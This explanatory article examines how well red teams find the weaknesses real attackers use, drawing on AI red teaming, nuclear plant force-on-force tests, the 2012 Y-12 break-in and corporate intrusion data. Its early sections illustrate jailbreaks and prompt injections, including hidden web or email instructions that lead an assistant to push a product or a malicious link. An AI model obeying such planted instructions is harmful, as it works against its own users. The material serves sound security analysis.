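# How well red teams find the weaknesses in AI systems that real attackers use

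## What a red team does and what its results are compared with

A red team is a group of people, or increasingly a program, that attacks a system with permission in order to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. Armies use red teams against their own war plans, companies against their own networks, and AI developers against their own models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) security glossary defines a red team as a group meant to “emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities”, so that the defenders learn what a successful attack would do to them and which of their measures work.

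A red team stands in for a real attacker, so its report is useful to the extent that it identifies the weaknesses a real attacker would find and use. A skilled and honest team can still miss some of these or report others that attackers wouldn't use.

### From war games to language models

The colour comes from a board game for officers. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, which the Prussian army adopted in 1812 and which had blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, give the Soviet Union the credit for the colour, so the genealogy is not quite settled.)

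The military later used the term "red team" more broadly. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a review by outside advisers to the Pentagon, counts devil's advocates and panels of independent experts as red teams, alongside the "surrogate adversaries" that play the enemy. Its remarks on how surrogate adversaries fail still apply. One failure is mirror-imaging, where the team attacks as its own side would and misses what the enemy's culture would lead the enemy to do. Another is scripting the exercise too tightly. The organisers of Millennium Challenge 2002, a large US military experiment, had promised the opposing force some free play, but in the board's account they controlled events so closely that it had none.

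The same review describes a more promising arrangement in the US missile defence programme, which regularly assigned about half a dozen young officers and civil servants to design countermeasures and often to build them. They had recent engineering degrees and no classified information about the defences. Several of the countermeasures reached flight tests, but the board could not tell whether the exercise had made much difference to the programme.

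Computer security adopted the idea in the 1980s, when, according to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency began sending teams against classified systems. By 2007 Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, was teaching a course on how to commission such work. *Red Teaming for Program Managers* (Robbins, Clem and colleagues, 2007) defines red teaming as authorised, adversary-based assessment for defensive purposes, and tells managers to ask “Secure from whom?” before anything else. Its first reason for keeping developers from testing their own work, that “You Find What You Look For”, applies just as well to red teams.

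The meaning of red teaming shifted again with AI. Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 80 operations by October 2024. Some were attacks in the old sense, such as attempts to steal data. In others, testers played ordinary users, such as a person in distress, to see whether the system would do harm unprovoked. A US executive order of October 2023, no longer in force, defined AI red teaming even more broadly, as structured testing for flaws, including discriminatory outputs. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six publicly documented exercises and found no agreement on scope, method or criteria. Practitioners interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) also differed. Those at contract testing firms spoke of simulating an adversary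 to find technical risks, while several interviewees emphasized catching harmful content early.

Two companies that both say they have red-teamed a model may have done quite different things. Testing for accidents is worthwhile, but an accident has no attacker to compare the test with. Comparing red teams with real attackers therefore requires the narrower meaning of red teaming, which is attacking a system with permission.

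### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and attack specifications

A jailbreak is a common kind of attack on language models, in which a user's input gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a publisher might train a chatbot never to reveal the endings of its detective novels. If a reader asks for a pub quiz with answers about one of the novels, and the chatbot names the murderer in one of the answers, the reader's request is a jailbreak.

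A prompt injection is a set of instructions that someone plants in material a model reads, so that the model acts against its user's wishes. Suppose a cook asks an AI assistant to summarise a web page with a bread recipe, and the page's owner has added a line, invisible to human readers, instructing any program to recommend the owner's flour. The injection has worked if the summary includes the recommendation. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a more harmful case, in which a scammer emails hidden instructions to someone whose assistant summarises the inbox, and the assistant then shows its user a malicious link.

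The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection. In a taxonomy of attacks on AI, NIST (2025) traces many of these weaknesses to the way applications send instructions and data to the language model through the same channel, which lets an attacker who can write the data add instructions.

People use the term "prompt injection" inconsistently. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined it, complained in a blog post that people often use it to mean jailbreaking (Willison, 2024). By his definition, which *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection requires an application that joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt, whereas jailbreaking attacks the safety filters inside the model. NIST instead calls an attack direct prompt injection when the user supplies the overriding instructions and indirect prompt injection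 when the instructions are in a document or web page. Only the indirect kind is prompt injection in the sense used above.

An attack specification states what the attackers must achieve, what access and knowledge they have, how much time and money they can use, and what they must leave alone. For the publisher's chatbot, the attackers might have two hours to get the name of the murderer in any of ten listed novels through the public chat window. They would know nothing about the chatbot's hidden instructions and would not be allowed to contact the publisher's staff. Security people usually include most of this in what they call a "threat model". Microsoft's version names the system, the actor the testers imitate, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. NIST classifies attackers by what they control (queries, documents that the model will read, training data, or the model itself) and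 by how much they know about how the model works.

These choices determine much of the result before the test begins. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a bank that hires people to break into its own vault. A bank worried about burglars will give the team lockpicks and rope, while one worried about a smooth talker will give it personnel files. If the team is trying to charm the branch staff, carrying lockpicks would only make them suspicious. If the bank equips the team for the wrong threat, the team fails to open the vault and the bank feels safer without good reason.

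### Four kinds of attack, from the evaluator outward

Tests of AI systems differ most in who designs the attack. The table orders four kinds of test by their distance from the evaluator, the person or organization doing the testing.

| Kind of attack | Who chooses goal and target | Who chooses the method | What the attacker gains from success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | Evaluator | Whoever compiled the list | Nothing |
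| Evaluator's adaptive attack | Evaluator | Evaluator, who revises it against the defence | A finding to report |
| Independent attacker | Organiser of the contest or bounty | Attacker | A prize or bounty |
| Real attacker | Attacker | Attacker | Money, data, forbidden help or whatever else the attack yields |

A fixed test set is a list of known attacks that stays the same whatever the defence does. Most of the 18 testing tools that CSET examined run prewritten prompts through a fixed process. This makes the tools cheap to run and models easy to compare by attack success rate, which is the fraction of attacks that a judge (a person, a rule or another model) counts as successful. But a list becomes outdated unless someone updates it, and a developer can fit a defence to it. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that such lists measure harms people have already thought of.

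An attack is adaptive if the attacker revises it based on how the defence works or responds. Microsoft's testers went through several rounds of attack and repair on the company's Phi-3 language models. Adaptive attacks are a much harder test than a fixed list of attacks, but the evaluator still decides what counts as a goal and when to stop.

Independent attackers who enter competitions or bounty schemes are the closest legal substitute for real adversaries. They choose their own methods, are paid for succeeding, and have no obligation to the defenders. There may be thousands of them, with habits that no hired team would share.

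Writers on AI security commonly call both adaptive attacks and competition entries "adversarial", meaning that somebody is trying to make the system fail. Readers can easily take the word to mean that an adversary designed the attack, which is true of neither. An adversary-designed attack is one whose goal, target and method come from someone who gains if it succeeds. An evaluator's own attack does not qualify, however ingenious it is. A contestant's entry comes closer, because the contestant has a real stake and chooses the method freely, but somebody else has picked the target and written the rules, and the contestant has no use for the forbidden output beyond the prize. The contestant also has to keep attacking the assigned target, whereas a criminal who finds it too well defended can switch to another.

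### Coverage and relevance

When people ask whether red teaming is reliable they tend to run two questions together. The first concerns omissions: of the weaknesses that attackers would use, what share does the red team find? Call this coverage. The other concerns the report that lands on the owner's desk: of the weaknesses in it, what share would attackers use? Call this relevance. (Anyone who has worked on search engines will recognise recall and precision.)

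Take an invented case. Attackers would use 10 weaknesses in some system. The red team reports 12. Four weaknesses are on both lists.

- Coverage = 4 ÷ 10 = 40%
- Relevance = 4 ÷ 12 = 33%

The team has missed six weaknesses that attackers would use and reported eight to the owner that attackers would ignore. Coverage and relevance can change independently. If the team adds six findings that no attacker would use, coverage stays at 40% while relevance falls to 4 out of 18, or 22%. A team that reports only one weakness, if it is one attackers would use, scores 100% on relevance and 10% on coverage.

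The main defect of both figures is that they treat all weaknesses as equal. If nine in ten attackers would use the same one of the ten weaknesses, finding it is worth more than the 10% it adds to coverage. Low relevance also doesn't always mean wasted effort, because attackers may turn to a weakness that nobody would use this year once the owner has fixed the easier ones.

There is some reason to worry about both the coverage and the relevance of AI red teaming. Feffer and colleagues report that crowdsourced testers with limited time kept returning to harms that were easy to provoke, so harder ones may have gone untested. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that researchers have put too much effort into methods that use a model's internal workings to compute exactly how to alter an input. They cite Apruzzese and colleagues, who examined 100 suspect web pages that had got past a machine-learning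 phishing filter and found cropping, masking and stretched logos. Handwritten jailbreaks also circulate on forums far more than computed ones.

That is decent evidence about the attackers of a few years ago, but weaker evidence for a general rule. As Bullwinkel and colleagues note, most models were easy to jailbreak at the time, so attackers didn't need harder methods. Better defences would change what attackers do, and could make previously irrelevant findings relevant.

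### Why nobody can measure either number directly

The invented case assumes that we know which ten weaknesses attackers would use. Knowing this would require a complete list of the system's weaknesses, which no one has, and a forecast of which ones attackers would discover and think worth using. Coverage therefore cannot be calculated, because its denominator is the unknown ten. The denominator for relevance is known, since it is the number of findings in the red team's report, but no one can tell which of the twelve findings an attacker would have used.

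Comparing a red team's findings with later attacks understates how well the team did, because attackers can't exploit weaknesses the owner has repaired. The more findings the owner repairs, the larger this error can be. Suppose the owner successfully repairs all twelve weaknesses the team found, and attackers then break in through the six it missed. Someone who compares the team's report with the record of break-ins will find no overlap and conclude that coverage and relevance were both zero, even though four of the repaired weaknesses were ones attackers would have used.

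Undetected attacks bias the count in the other direction. If the defenders notice attacks through only three of the six remaining weaknesses, someone who knew about the four prevented ones would still put coverage at 4 out of 7, or 57%, when it is really 4 out of 10, or 40%. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel, because the first depends on how diligently the owner makes repairs and the second on how quietly the attackers work.

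Weaknesses in AI models are also hard to count. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that testers can usually reproduce and explain a conventional software flaw, but a prompt that draws a harmful answer from a model may work only some of the time, and testers have little insight into why it worked or what other prompts would do the same. Whether two differently worded jailbreaks count as one weakness or two is therefore partly subjective, and both fractions depend on the answer. Outsiders often don't even have the red team's findings to compare. Of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, only three led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and only one led to the release of a full set of attacks, which contained 38,961.

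The remaining evidence is indirect. Some guarded sites and company networks have had both exercises and real intrusions. When separate teams search the same system, the overlap between their findings gives a rough idea of how much they all missed. Researchers can attack a defence that passed its developer's tests, using new methods designed for that defence. Developers can also offer the public prizes for finding weaknesses after the hired testers have finished. Providers of AI services record some of the attacks they detect in real use.

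Relevance is harder to measure this way than coverage. The best test would be to leave findings unrepaired and watch whether anyone uses them, but the findings that owners leave unrepaired are mostly those they already think unimportant, so the sample is poor. For coverage, a single break-in through a weakness that was present during the test but absent from the report proves that the red team missed something. A year without such a break-in could mean that the team found everything, but it could as easily mean that no capable attacker tried, or that one did and the defenders never noticed.

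## Mock attacks on nuclear sites and the 2012 break-in at Y-12

Guards at American nuclear sites have fought mock attackers for more than forty years. In 2012, three real intruders cut through the fences of the Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which processes and stores enriched uranium. The Department of Energy is responsible for Y-12 and the other nuclear weapons sites, and tests their guards under its own rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees commercial power plants, whose owners, known as licensees, employ private guards. The best statistics on mock attacks come from the power plants, but the best-documented intrusion was at Y-12, so no single site has both a long test record and a serious attack to compare it with.

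### How the NRC stages an attack

Every nuclear power plant must be able to defend itself against a "design basis threat", an official description of the attackers' number, training, weapons and tactics. The NRC tests each plant about once every three years in a force-on-force inspection. In 2025, an inspection had two phases, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*.

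In the planning phase, inspectors walked round the site, noted the number and positions of its defenders, and played out attacks on a mock-up of the plant. Serving members of the US Special Operations Command then helped them write scenarios for a live attack on the weak points. In the live phase, a mock adversary force carried out the scenarios, normally two per inspection, using electronic gear in place of weapons and explosives. The attackers won if they reached and "destroyed" a complete target set. A target set is the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or uncover the spent fuel.

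The guards know that the mock attack is coming. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* says the plant gets advance notice for safety and logistical reasons, since it needs one set of guards to take part in the exercise and another to keep protecting the site. That is sensible, but it means the exercise cannot show whether guards would recognise an attack on an ordinary night.

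Accounts differ on who used to play the attackers. According to the NRC, before September 2001 plant operators assembled the mock force themselves, often from their own guards, guards from other plants and state police. But Edwin Lyman writes in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026) that the NRC provided the force. Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the agency. Today the attackers train to NRC standards, and the agency requires them to be clearly separate from the plant's guards. They still carry out a plan that someone else wrote, so they have less freedom than contestants in an open competition.

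The NRC sorted the 2025 results into four categories. An exercise was "effective" if the guards carried out their protective strategy as the approved plans required, and "ineffective" if they did not. It was "marginal" if the attackers destroyed part but not all of a target set, and "indeterminate" if an anomaly, such as a breakdown in exercise control, had skewed the outcome. Guards who beat the attackers by improvising in ways the site's strategy had not anticipated could also produce an indeterminate result, so the exercise tests the plan at least as much as the guards.

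### Who decides how strong the attackers are

The design basis threat is an attack specification, and people argued over it well before any mock attack began. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the NRC had revised the threat in April 2003. The revision increased the number of attackers, expanded the list of weapons and allowed for a larger vehicle bomb. NRC staff based the number of attackers partly on the size of terrorist cells worldwide. They also assumed that several cells acting together, as on September 11, would not necessarily choose the same plant.

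The staff had originally recommended including some further weapons in the threat that plants must defend against. Industry representatives objected that these were too expensive to defend against, or that only an "enemy of the United States" would have them. An NRC rule dating from 1967 excuses plants from defending against such an enemy. (Officials told GAO that the commission wrote the rule with a Cuban attack on a Florida plant in mind.) The staff then dropped certain weapons, a change NRC officials attributed to further analysis of intelligence. GAO called the overall process generally logical, but concluded that it had created the appearance that the industry's view of what it could reasonably defend against had shaped the NRC's definition of the threat.

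Some limit is unavoidable, because a private guard force cannot be expected to shoot down aircraft. The NRC openly treats the design basis threat as the attack that plants must be ready for, which is smaller than the largest possible attack. But even an effective exercise is evidence only of how a plant would fare against the attackers in the specification. If real attackers would bring the weapons that the staff removed, the exercises will miss those attacks however skilled the mock attackers are.

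### Failure rates before and after 2001

Between 1991 and 2001 the NRC ran its mock attacks under a programme called Operational Safeguards Response Evaluations. By 1998, according to Lyman, it had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and at 27 of them (47%) the guards had failed to stop the attackers from simulating the destruction of enough equipment to cause a meltdown. The failure rate would presumably have been higher if the owners had not strengthened their security ahead of the tests. An NRC (1998) press release confirms that 11 facilities had not yet been tested, which matches Lyman's figure of 57, but the count of 27 failures comes from Lyman.

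NRC managers cancelled the programme that summer. David Orrik, a former Navy SEAL who led the tests, filed a formal dissent. Other staff supported him, and the dispute reached the press. On 4 November the NRC (1998) said it was misleading to report that it had stopped testing plants' defences, because other inspections and the plants' own compliance programmes continued. Six days later its chairman, Shirley Ann Jackson, reinstated the mock attacks.

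The industry then proposed that plants run their own exercises while the NRC observed. Orrik dissented again, calling this "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". According to Lyman, the NRC was about to accept the proposal when the September 11 attacks made that politically impossible. In 2005 Congress passed a law requiring force-on-force exercises every three years.

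Later failure rates are much lower. The table uses the NRC's annual figures. The news site eNewsPF reported those for 2009 and 2010, and Power Magazine reported those for 2014 in *Nuclear Power Plant Security Forces Fare Better on Inspections than TSA Agents*.

| Period | Tests counted | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1998 | 57 plants | 27 | 47% |
| 2009 | 22 inspections | 3 | 14% |
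| 2010 | 24 inspections | 2 | 8% |
| 2014 | 23 exercises | 1 | 4% |
| 2023 | 35 exercises | 1 | 3% |
| 2025 | 33 exercises | 2 | 6% |

The NRC recorded eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025, with no more than two in any year. The plants have very probably improved. The industry estimated that they spent over $1.2 billion on security between September 2001 and GAO's report, and even Lyman accepts that they perform significantly better than in the 1990s. He estimates that 5 to 10% of plants now fail each year.

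The tests also changed, so the fall from 47% to 6% doesn't measure how much the guards improved. Some changes made the tests harder, such as the attacking force's larger size and professional training. If those were the only changes, the guards' improvement would be greater than the figures suggest.

Other differences also make the later figures look better. The 47% is a share of plants, whereas most of the recent rates are shares of exercises, and a plant that goes through two exercises has two chances to fail. In 2025 the two ineffective exercises were 6% of the 33 held, but if they took place at different sites, 11% of the 18 inspections included a failure. The recent figures also put marginal and indeterminate exercises in separate categories. Finally, the NRC now visits each plant every three years instead of about every eight, which gives owners more opportunity to learn what the inspectors'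 attacks are like and build a defence around them.

Leaks are another problem. GAO's staff watched three force-on-force inspections and, for one of the mock attacks, saw a lapse in keeping the scenario secret that may have helped the guards do better. Three inspections are too few to estimate how often this happens, but a similar, larger lapse had already occurred at Y-12.

### The guards who won all four fights

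A live exercise at Y-12 cost between $50,000 and $85,000 in 2003, so the site used a computer to simulate attacks and then tested selected simulations with real people. On 26 June it staged four of these tests. The simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two, but the guards won all four. The site manager became suspicious and began an inquiry, which the department's inspector general then took up.

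The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) confirmed the manager's suspicions. The day before the test, two guards who were due to take part had watched the computer simulations of all four scenarios. Both denied that this had affected their actions. But the investigators watched the same simulations and found that certain events would reveal which attack was beginning. They judged the results tainted and advised against relying on them.

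The investigators also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors, several of whom described similar conduct going back to the mid-1980s. They said managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would target, and whether to expect a diversion. They also said guards had parked trucks in useful places to shoot from, and some had put tape, mud or Vaseline over the sensors that register simulated gunshots, or put the batteries in backwards. Before one exercise in late 2000 or early 2001, guards reportedly knew the target and the exact number of attackers, and had about three weeks to prepare.

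The inspector general's staff found this testimony compelling but had no documents to support or refute it. Two employees of Wackenhut, the contractor that supplied the guards, denied passing on secret information. They said that training and tests both concentrated on the site's most vulnerable areas, so a guard could easily mistake training for leaked information about the tests. That could explain some of the stories, but it hardly explains how guards would know the exact number of attackers.

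Wackenhut helped plan the tests in detail and supplied the guards being tested, and the department evaluated the company's performance when setting its fee. In 2003 the guards won all four tests, which would have looked like good guarding on its own. The manager could spot the problem only because there was a prediction to compare the result with.

### Three intruders at the uranium building

In the early hours of 28 July 2012, three people cut through three fences at Y-12 and reached the building that holds its highly enriched uranium. ExchangeMonitor's *HSS Report Reveals Details About Y-12 Security Breach* (2014) describes them as elderly peace activists. They defaced the outside of the building and beat on the wall with a hammer. The site planned to spend about $150 million on security that year.

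The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found that guards knew alarms had gone off, but no one promptly went to look. A guard inside the building searched for the cause with a movable camera, which the rules allowed for this purpose only if it was locked in position, and failed to notice the intruders when they appeared on the screen. Another guard silenced an alarm without looking outside. A fixed camera that covered the spot had been broken for about six months. Guards who heard the hammering assumed it came from maintenance workers, who they said often turned up after dark without warning. The first officer to reach the scene stayed in the patrol car for a while, answering a supervisor's call, and reported not noticing the trespassers until they walked up and surrendered.

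Yet since at least 2010, the contractors' reporting systems and federal oversight had both indicated that the site's physical security worked as intended. But senior officials said that the local federal office based its favourable quarterly reports on the contractors' self-assessments. The National Nuclear Security Administration (the part of the department that runs the weapons sites) then used those reports to rate the contractors highly, so its ratings also depended on the contractors' self-assessments.

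In May 2012 the department's Office of Health, Safety and Security made a more independent assessment of the alarms and found that they had a high probability of detecting intruders. The inspector general did not dispute this but pointed out that the review covered only the alarm system. The alarms did go off during the break-in, although the investigators thought that another feature, which was out of order, would probably have exposed the intruders sooner. The review was mostly right about the alarms, but the human response to them failed.

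The weaknesses were not hard to find, either. Contractor and federal officials received a daily list of broken security equipment, but nobody had evaluated whether the combined outages left part of the site exposed. A red team that reported the broken camera would have told managers something they already knew. The Office of Health, Safety and Security later concluded, according to ExchangeMonitor, that poor oversight had "essentially blinded" senior managers to the condition of the site's defences.

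The Department of Energy responded to the break-in with a full inspection, which included a written test of the guards' knowledge. At about 11 p.m. on 29 August, the night before the test, an inspector found a copy in the patrol vehicle of the official escorting him. *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012), by the department's Office of Inspector General, traced how it got there. The inspecting office had sent the questions and answers, encrypted, to the company operating Y-12 to have their accuracy checked. That company forwarded them to the guard contractor. An officer there emailed them to the shift captains as a study aid, warning that "it would not be a good idea for these to be left lying around", and they spread from the captains to lieutenants and ordinary guards. Everyone involved denied intending to cheat, but the investigators found this hard to believe.

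The inspecting office said it showed the contractor the test because federal officials at such sites often knew too little about guard operations to check the questions themselves. The National Nuclear Security Administration denied that its oversight system was partly to blame for the leak, which it attributed to a contractor official's abuse of trust. Both the system and the official could have been at fault, since the people who know a site well enough to correct a test are often the people it is supposed to examine.

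### What the break-in can and cannot prove

The three protesters at Y-12 surrendered to the first guard they met, so their break-in is weak evidence of how an armed attack would have gone. They got no further than the outside of the uranium building, so they did not test the building's own defences. They also did not test the tactical teams and armoured patrols that the site deployed once a supervisor had arrived. Either might have stopped armed attackers. But armed attackers would have moved faster than three elderly people with a hammer, and the guards' slow response would have given them a head start.

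The break-in refutes the claim in the quarterly reports that the site's systems and guards were performing well. Even if the intruders met an unusually bad shift, other nights would probably have gone badly too, because the site had lasting problems. The camera had been broken for months, the repair backlog was growing, and a senior official thought that false alarms had helped to make the guards complacent.

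The comparison with mock attacks is weaker because none of the assessments that the inspector general cited from before the break-in was a mock attack, so they don't show what a force-on-force exercise at Y-12 that summer would have found. But there is reason to think an announced exercise would have missed the main weakness. Guards at Y-12 took hammering on the wall for building work, which guards expecting an attack wouldn't do. An exercise can measure how well guards fight once they realize they are under attack, but the guards at Y-12 failed before that point.

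There is even less evidence for the power plants. Most have never faced a real attack, so nobody knows how well the 30 effective exercises of 2025 predict performance against people trying to cause a meltdown. NRC and intelligence officials told GAO in 2006 that they knew of no specific plan to attack a plant, although the September 11 plotters had considered nuclear plants as targets. According to Lyman, who cites the official commission on the attacks, the plotters rejected a plant near New York partly because they wrongly thought the airspace around it was defended. A plant can therefore go unattacked for decades because attackers overestimate its defences.

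### Letting plants write their own attacks

In April 2026 the NRC voted to give licensees a larger part in these tests. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026), which dates the vote to 3 April, says the new process "better incorporates licensee resources into the development of exercise scenarios" while the agency keeps its power to review and approve those scenarios. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) quotes Lyman calling the replacement a "stage-managed event", like professional wrestling, in which the NRC may only watch "exercises run entirely by plant managers and personnel".

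The difference arises largely because the agency's backgrounder describes the first stage of a two-stage change, and Lyman's objection concerns the second. The commissioners approved both stages in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), dated 2 April and released the next day. During the current three-year cycle, which ends in 2028, the NRC continues to conduct its own exercise at each plant, and licensees may take a larger role in writing the scenario. After that, the agency is to observe a single exercise that the licensee conducts. The commissioners also told staff to prepare to move away from the mock attackers and laser equipment that the NRC now provides.

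The NRC staff's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) set out the division of labour for the current cycle. The NRC chooses the target sets, the lines of attack and the elements of the assumed threat to include. A licensee that accepts the option writes the scenario, the attackers' detailed mission and the instructions for the exercise controllers, and submits them for approval. The staff expected most or all licensees to accept. They did not propose the second stage. They wanted two exercises per visit, because a single one may end quickly or test only a narrow line of attack, but the commissioners kept the number at one.

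Jeremy Groom, acting head of the NRC's reactor office, defended the change in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). He said that the agency would still pick the target and that licensees' input would add realism, because "They know their facilities better than we do". A plant employee could devise a nastier attack than a visiting inspector could, and real attackers might have an insider's help, but the plant has little to gain from devising such an attack. The guard contractor at Y-12 also knew the site better than anyone, and the inspector general questioned whether it should both plan the tests and take part in them.

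The NRC is responding by reducing the consequences of losing an exercise. It is dropping the labels "effective" and "ineffective", and a loss will no longer count as a violation in itself, although plants must still correct the deficiencies it reveals. NRC staff argued that the labels had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios. If owners preferred easy scenarios mainly because they feared a bad mark, removing the mark should help. But they still have a financial reason to prefer them, because they must pay for repairs and extra guards when an exercise reveals a weakness.

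The staff also planned to narrow the mock attacks. A scoring system, which the industry is developing for the NRC to evaluate, would limit how many elements of the assumed threat a scenario may combine. Exercises would also omit some tactics that the staff considered hard to simulate and unfair to the defenders. Other inspections would assess those tactics on paper or on site. The staff acknowledged that this could make people think exercises no longer test the full threat, which would be true at least for the omitted tactics.

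The 2005 law requires the NRC to conduct the evaluations and to mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the results, though it lets the commission decide what mitigation is "necessary and appropriate". Lyman calls the planned handover legally dubious. The commissioners have not said whether the NRC will still choose the targets once licensees run the exercises. The staff's plan for the transition is due by June 2028. The staff expect the annual report to Congress to stop giving formal outcomes, so the two ineffective exercises of 2025 may be among the last that the NRC publishes.

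## Red-team exercises and recorded intrusions in company networks

Company networks offer far more material for comparison than nuclear sites do, because criminals attack them every day and red teams attack many of the same ones. Expel, which monitors its customers' systems for intrusions, sees both kinds of attack. *When red teams go off the rails, who's at fault?* (Shank and Nahorney, 2026), by two Expel employees, compares the exercises with the real attacks. It concludes that red teams put too much effort into things attackers rarely do, but its data support only part of that conclusion.

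### The stages of an intrusion

Shank and Nahorney sorted the attacks by stage, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. A hypothetical theft of a furniture company's customer records illustrates the main stages.

An intruder tricks a clerk into typing her password into a fake login page and logs in as her (initial access). The intruder then runs a program on her computer (execution), sets it to start again whenever the machine restarts (persistence), and disguises it so that security software doesn't detect it (defence evasion). The intruder then looks for what machines and files the company has (discovery). The clerk's account can't open the customer records, so the intruder finds an administrator's password stored on her computer (credential access), uses it to gain wider rights (privilege escalation), and moves on to the server that holds the records (lateral movement).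 Throughout, the intruder controls the program from another computer (command and control). The intruder then copies the records out (exfiltration) and encrypts the originals to demand a ransom (impact).

Real intruders often skip stages, repeat them or change their order.

### Where red teams and attackers differed

The comparison uses Expel's annual threat report (2026), which divides the "tens of thousands" of incidents the company investigated in 2025 into three groups. Attacks on user accounts, usually with stolen passwords, made up 68.6%. Another 29% were on endpoints, meaning employees' computers and company servers. The remaining 2.5% were on cloud infrastructure, the computing and storage that companies rent from firms such as Amazon and Google. Red-team exercises made up 32.2% of the cloud incidents, more than any other category, and 11.2% of the endpoint incidents.

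Multiplying the percentages shows that cloud exercises were about 0.8% of all incidents and endpoint exercises about 3.2%. Red teams therefore set off roughly four times as many incidents on endpoints as in the cloud, and the 32.2% does not measure the share of their effort that they devote to the cloud. Real attackers favoured endpoints even more heavily. If we leave out user accounts, for which Expel has no red-team category, about 20% of the red-team incidents were in the cloud, compared with about 6% of the real ones.

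The table lists the differences that Shank and Nahorney discuss.

| System | Stage | More common among |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Initial access | Red teams |
| Cloud | Privilege escalation | Red teams |
| Cloud | Lateral movement | Red teams only |
| Cloud | Discovery | Attackers |
| Cloud | Impact | Attackers |
| Cloud | Command and control | Attackers only |
| Endpoints | Credential access | Red teams, by 17 percentage points |
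| Endpoints | Defence evasion | Attackers, by 13 percentage points |
| Endpoints | Persistence | Attackers only |
| Endpoints | Exfiltration | Attackers only |

The differences in the cloud were small, within about 5 percentage points, but those on endpoints were much larger. Shank and Nahorney suspect that attackers rarely need to hunt for passwords on an endpoint because they have already obtained them by phishing, and because their initial access is often enough for what they want to do.

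### Incentives, rules of engagement and old habits

Shank and Nahorney mainly blame the way clients judge red teams. A client who pays for an attack and hears that the team couldn't get in may doubt the team's skill and hire another one next year. This gives testers a reason to get in by any means and to report something impressive. That fits the emphasis on initial access and privilege escalation, and the search for passwords, since a list of stolen passwords looks good in a report. But Shank and Nahorney infer the motive from the pattern, without data on how clients pay or rehire their testers. Incentives also don't explain the absence of persistence well, because a foothold that survived a restart would look good in a report too.

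The second explanation is the rules of engagement, the agreement between the red team and the system's owner about what the team may do, what it must leave alone and who is responsible for what. No company wants its testers to delete a working database or take its customers' data. This is probably the main reason red teams stop short of exfiltration and impact, and Shank and Nahorney think it might also explain the missing persistence. These stages still matter, because if nobody tries to take data out, the company never learns whether its staff would notice. A team could often test this by planting fake records and stealing those.

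Red teams may do some of their lateral movement out of habit. In the cloud, Expel saw them try techniques meant for networks of office computers, and it saw no real attackers do the same. A single stolen cloud password can give an attacker so much access that they don't need to move from machine to machine. The attacker still has to find out what the password opens, which would explain why discovery was more common in real attacks.

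### How much the comparison can show

Expel's data include only the intrusions, real or simulated, that someone detects, and Expel tries to end the real ones quickly. *Same playbook, different year* (2026), a summary of Expel's annual report, puts 62.4% of its detections at initial access or execution. Exfiltration accounted for 0.8% of incident alerts and impact for 0.3%. Expel can remove a real intruder before they move to a second machine, but a red team may get that far if the customer explains that it is an exercise and lets it continue. Some red teams also start inside the network, with access that the customer has given them. Either practice could make lateral movement look specific to red teams, even if real attackers would have done it given time.

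Shank and Nahorney publish no raw counts. If Expel handled 20,000 incidents, about 500 were in the cloud, and about 160 of those came from red-team exercises. A gap of 5 percentage points would then be eight incidents, which one busy exercise could produce. The larger endpoint gaps are harder to attribute to chance. The period the data cover is also unclear, because the annual report covers 2025 but the post attributes several of the exfiltration incidents to attacks in early 2026.

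Leaving out incidents involving user accounts is a serious gap. They made up more than two thirds of Expel's incidents, so the comparison cannot show whether red teams neglect or overuse the most common way in. Expel's customers are also not a random sample of companies, because they all chose to pay for monitoring. Expel has a commercial interest too, and the post recommends the company's own annual report as a starting point for planning exercises.

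Red Canary, a rival company, reached a more reassuring conclusion. Its *Adversary emulation and testing* (2024) attributes about 24% of the threats it detected in 2023, nearly 6,000 in all, to testing. Red Canary found that the threats customers tested correlated closely with those it saw in real attacks, including in their ranking. One was Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from Windows computers. Shank and Nahorney call such password theft a red-team staple, and Red Canary counts Mimikatz among the tools highly prevalent in real incidents.

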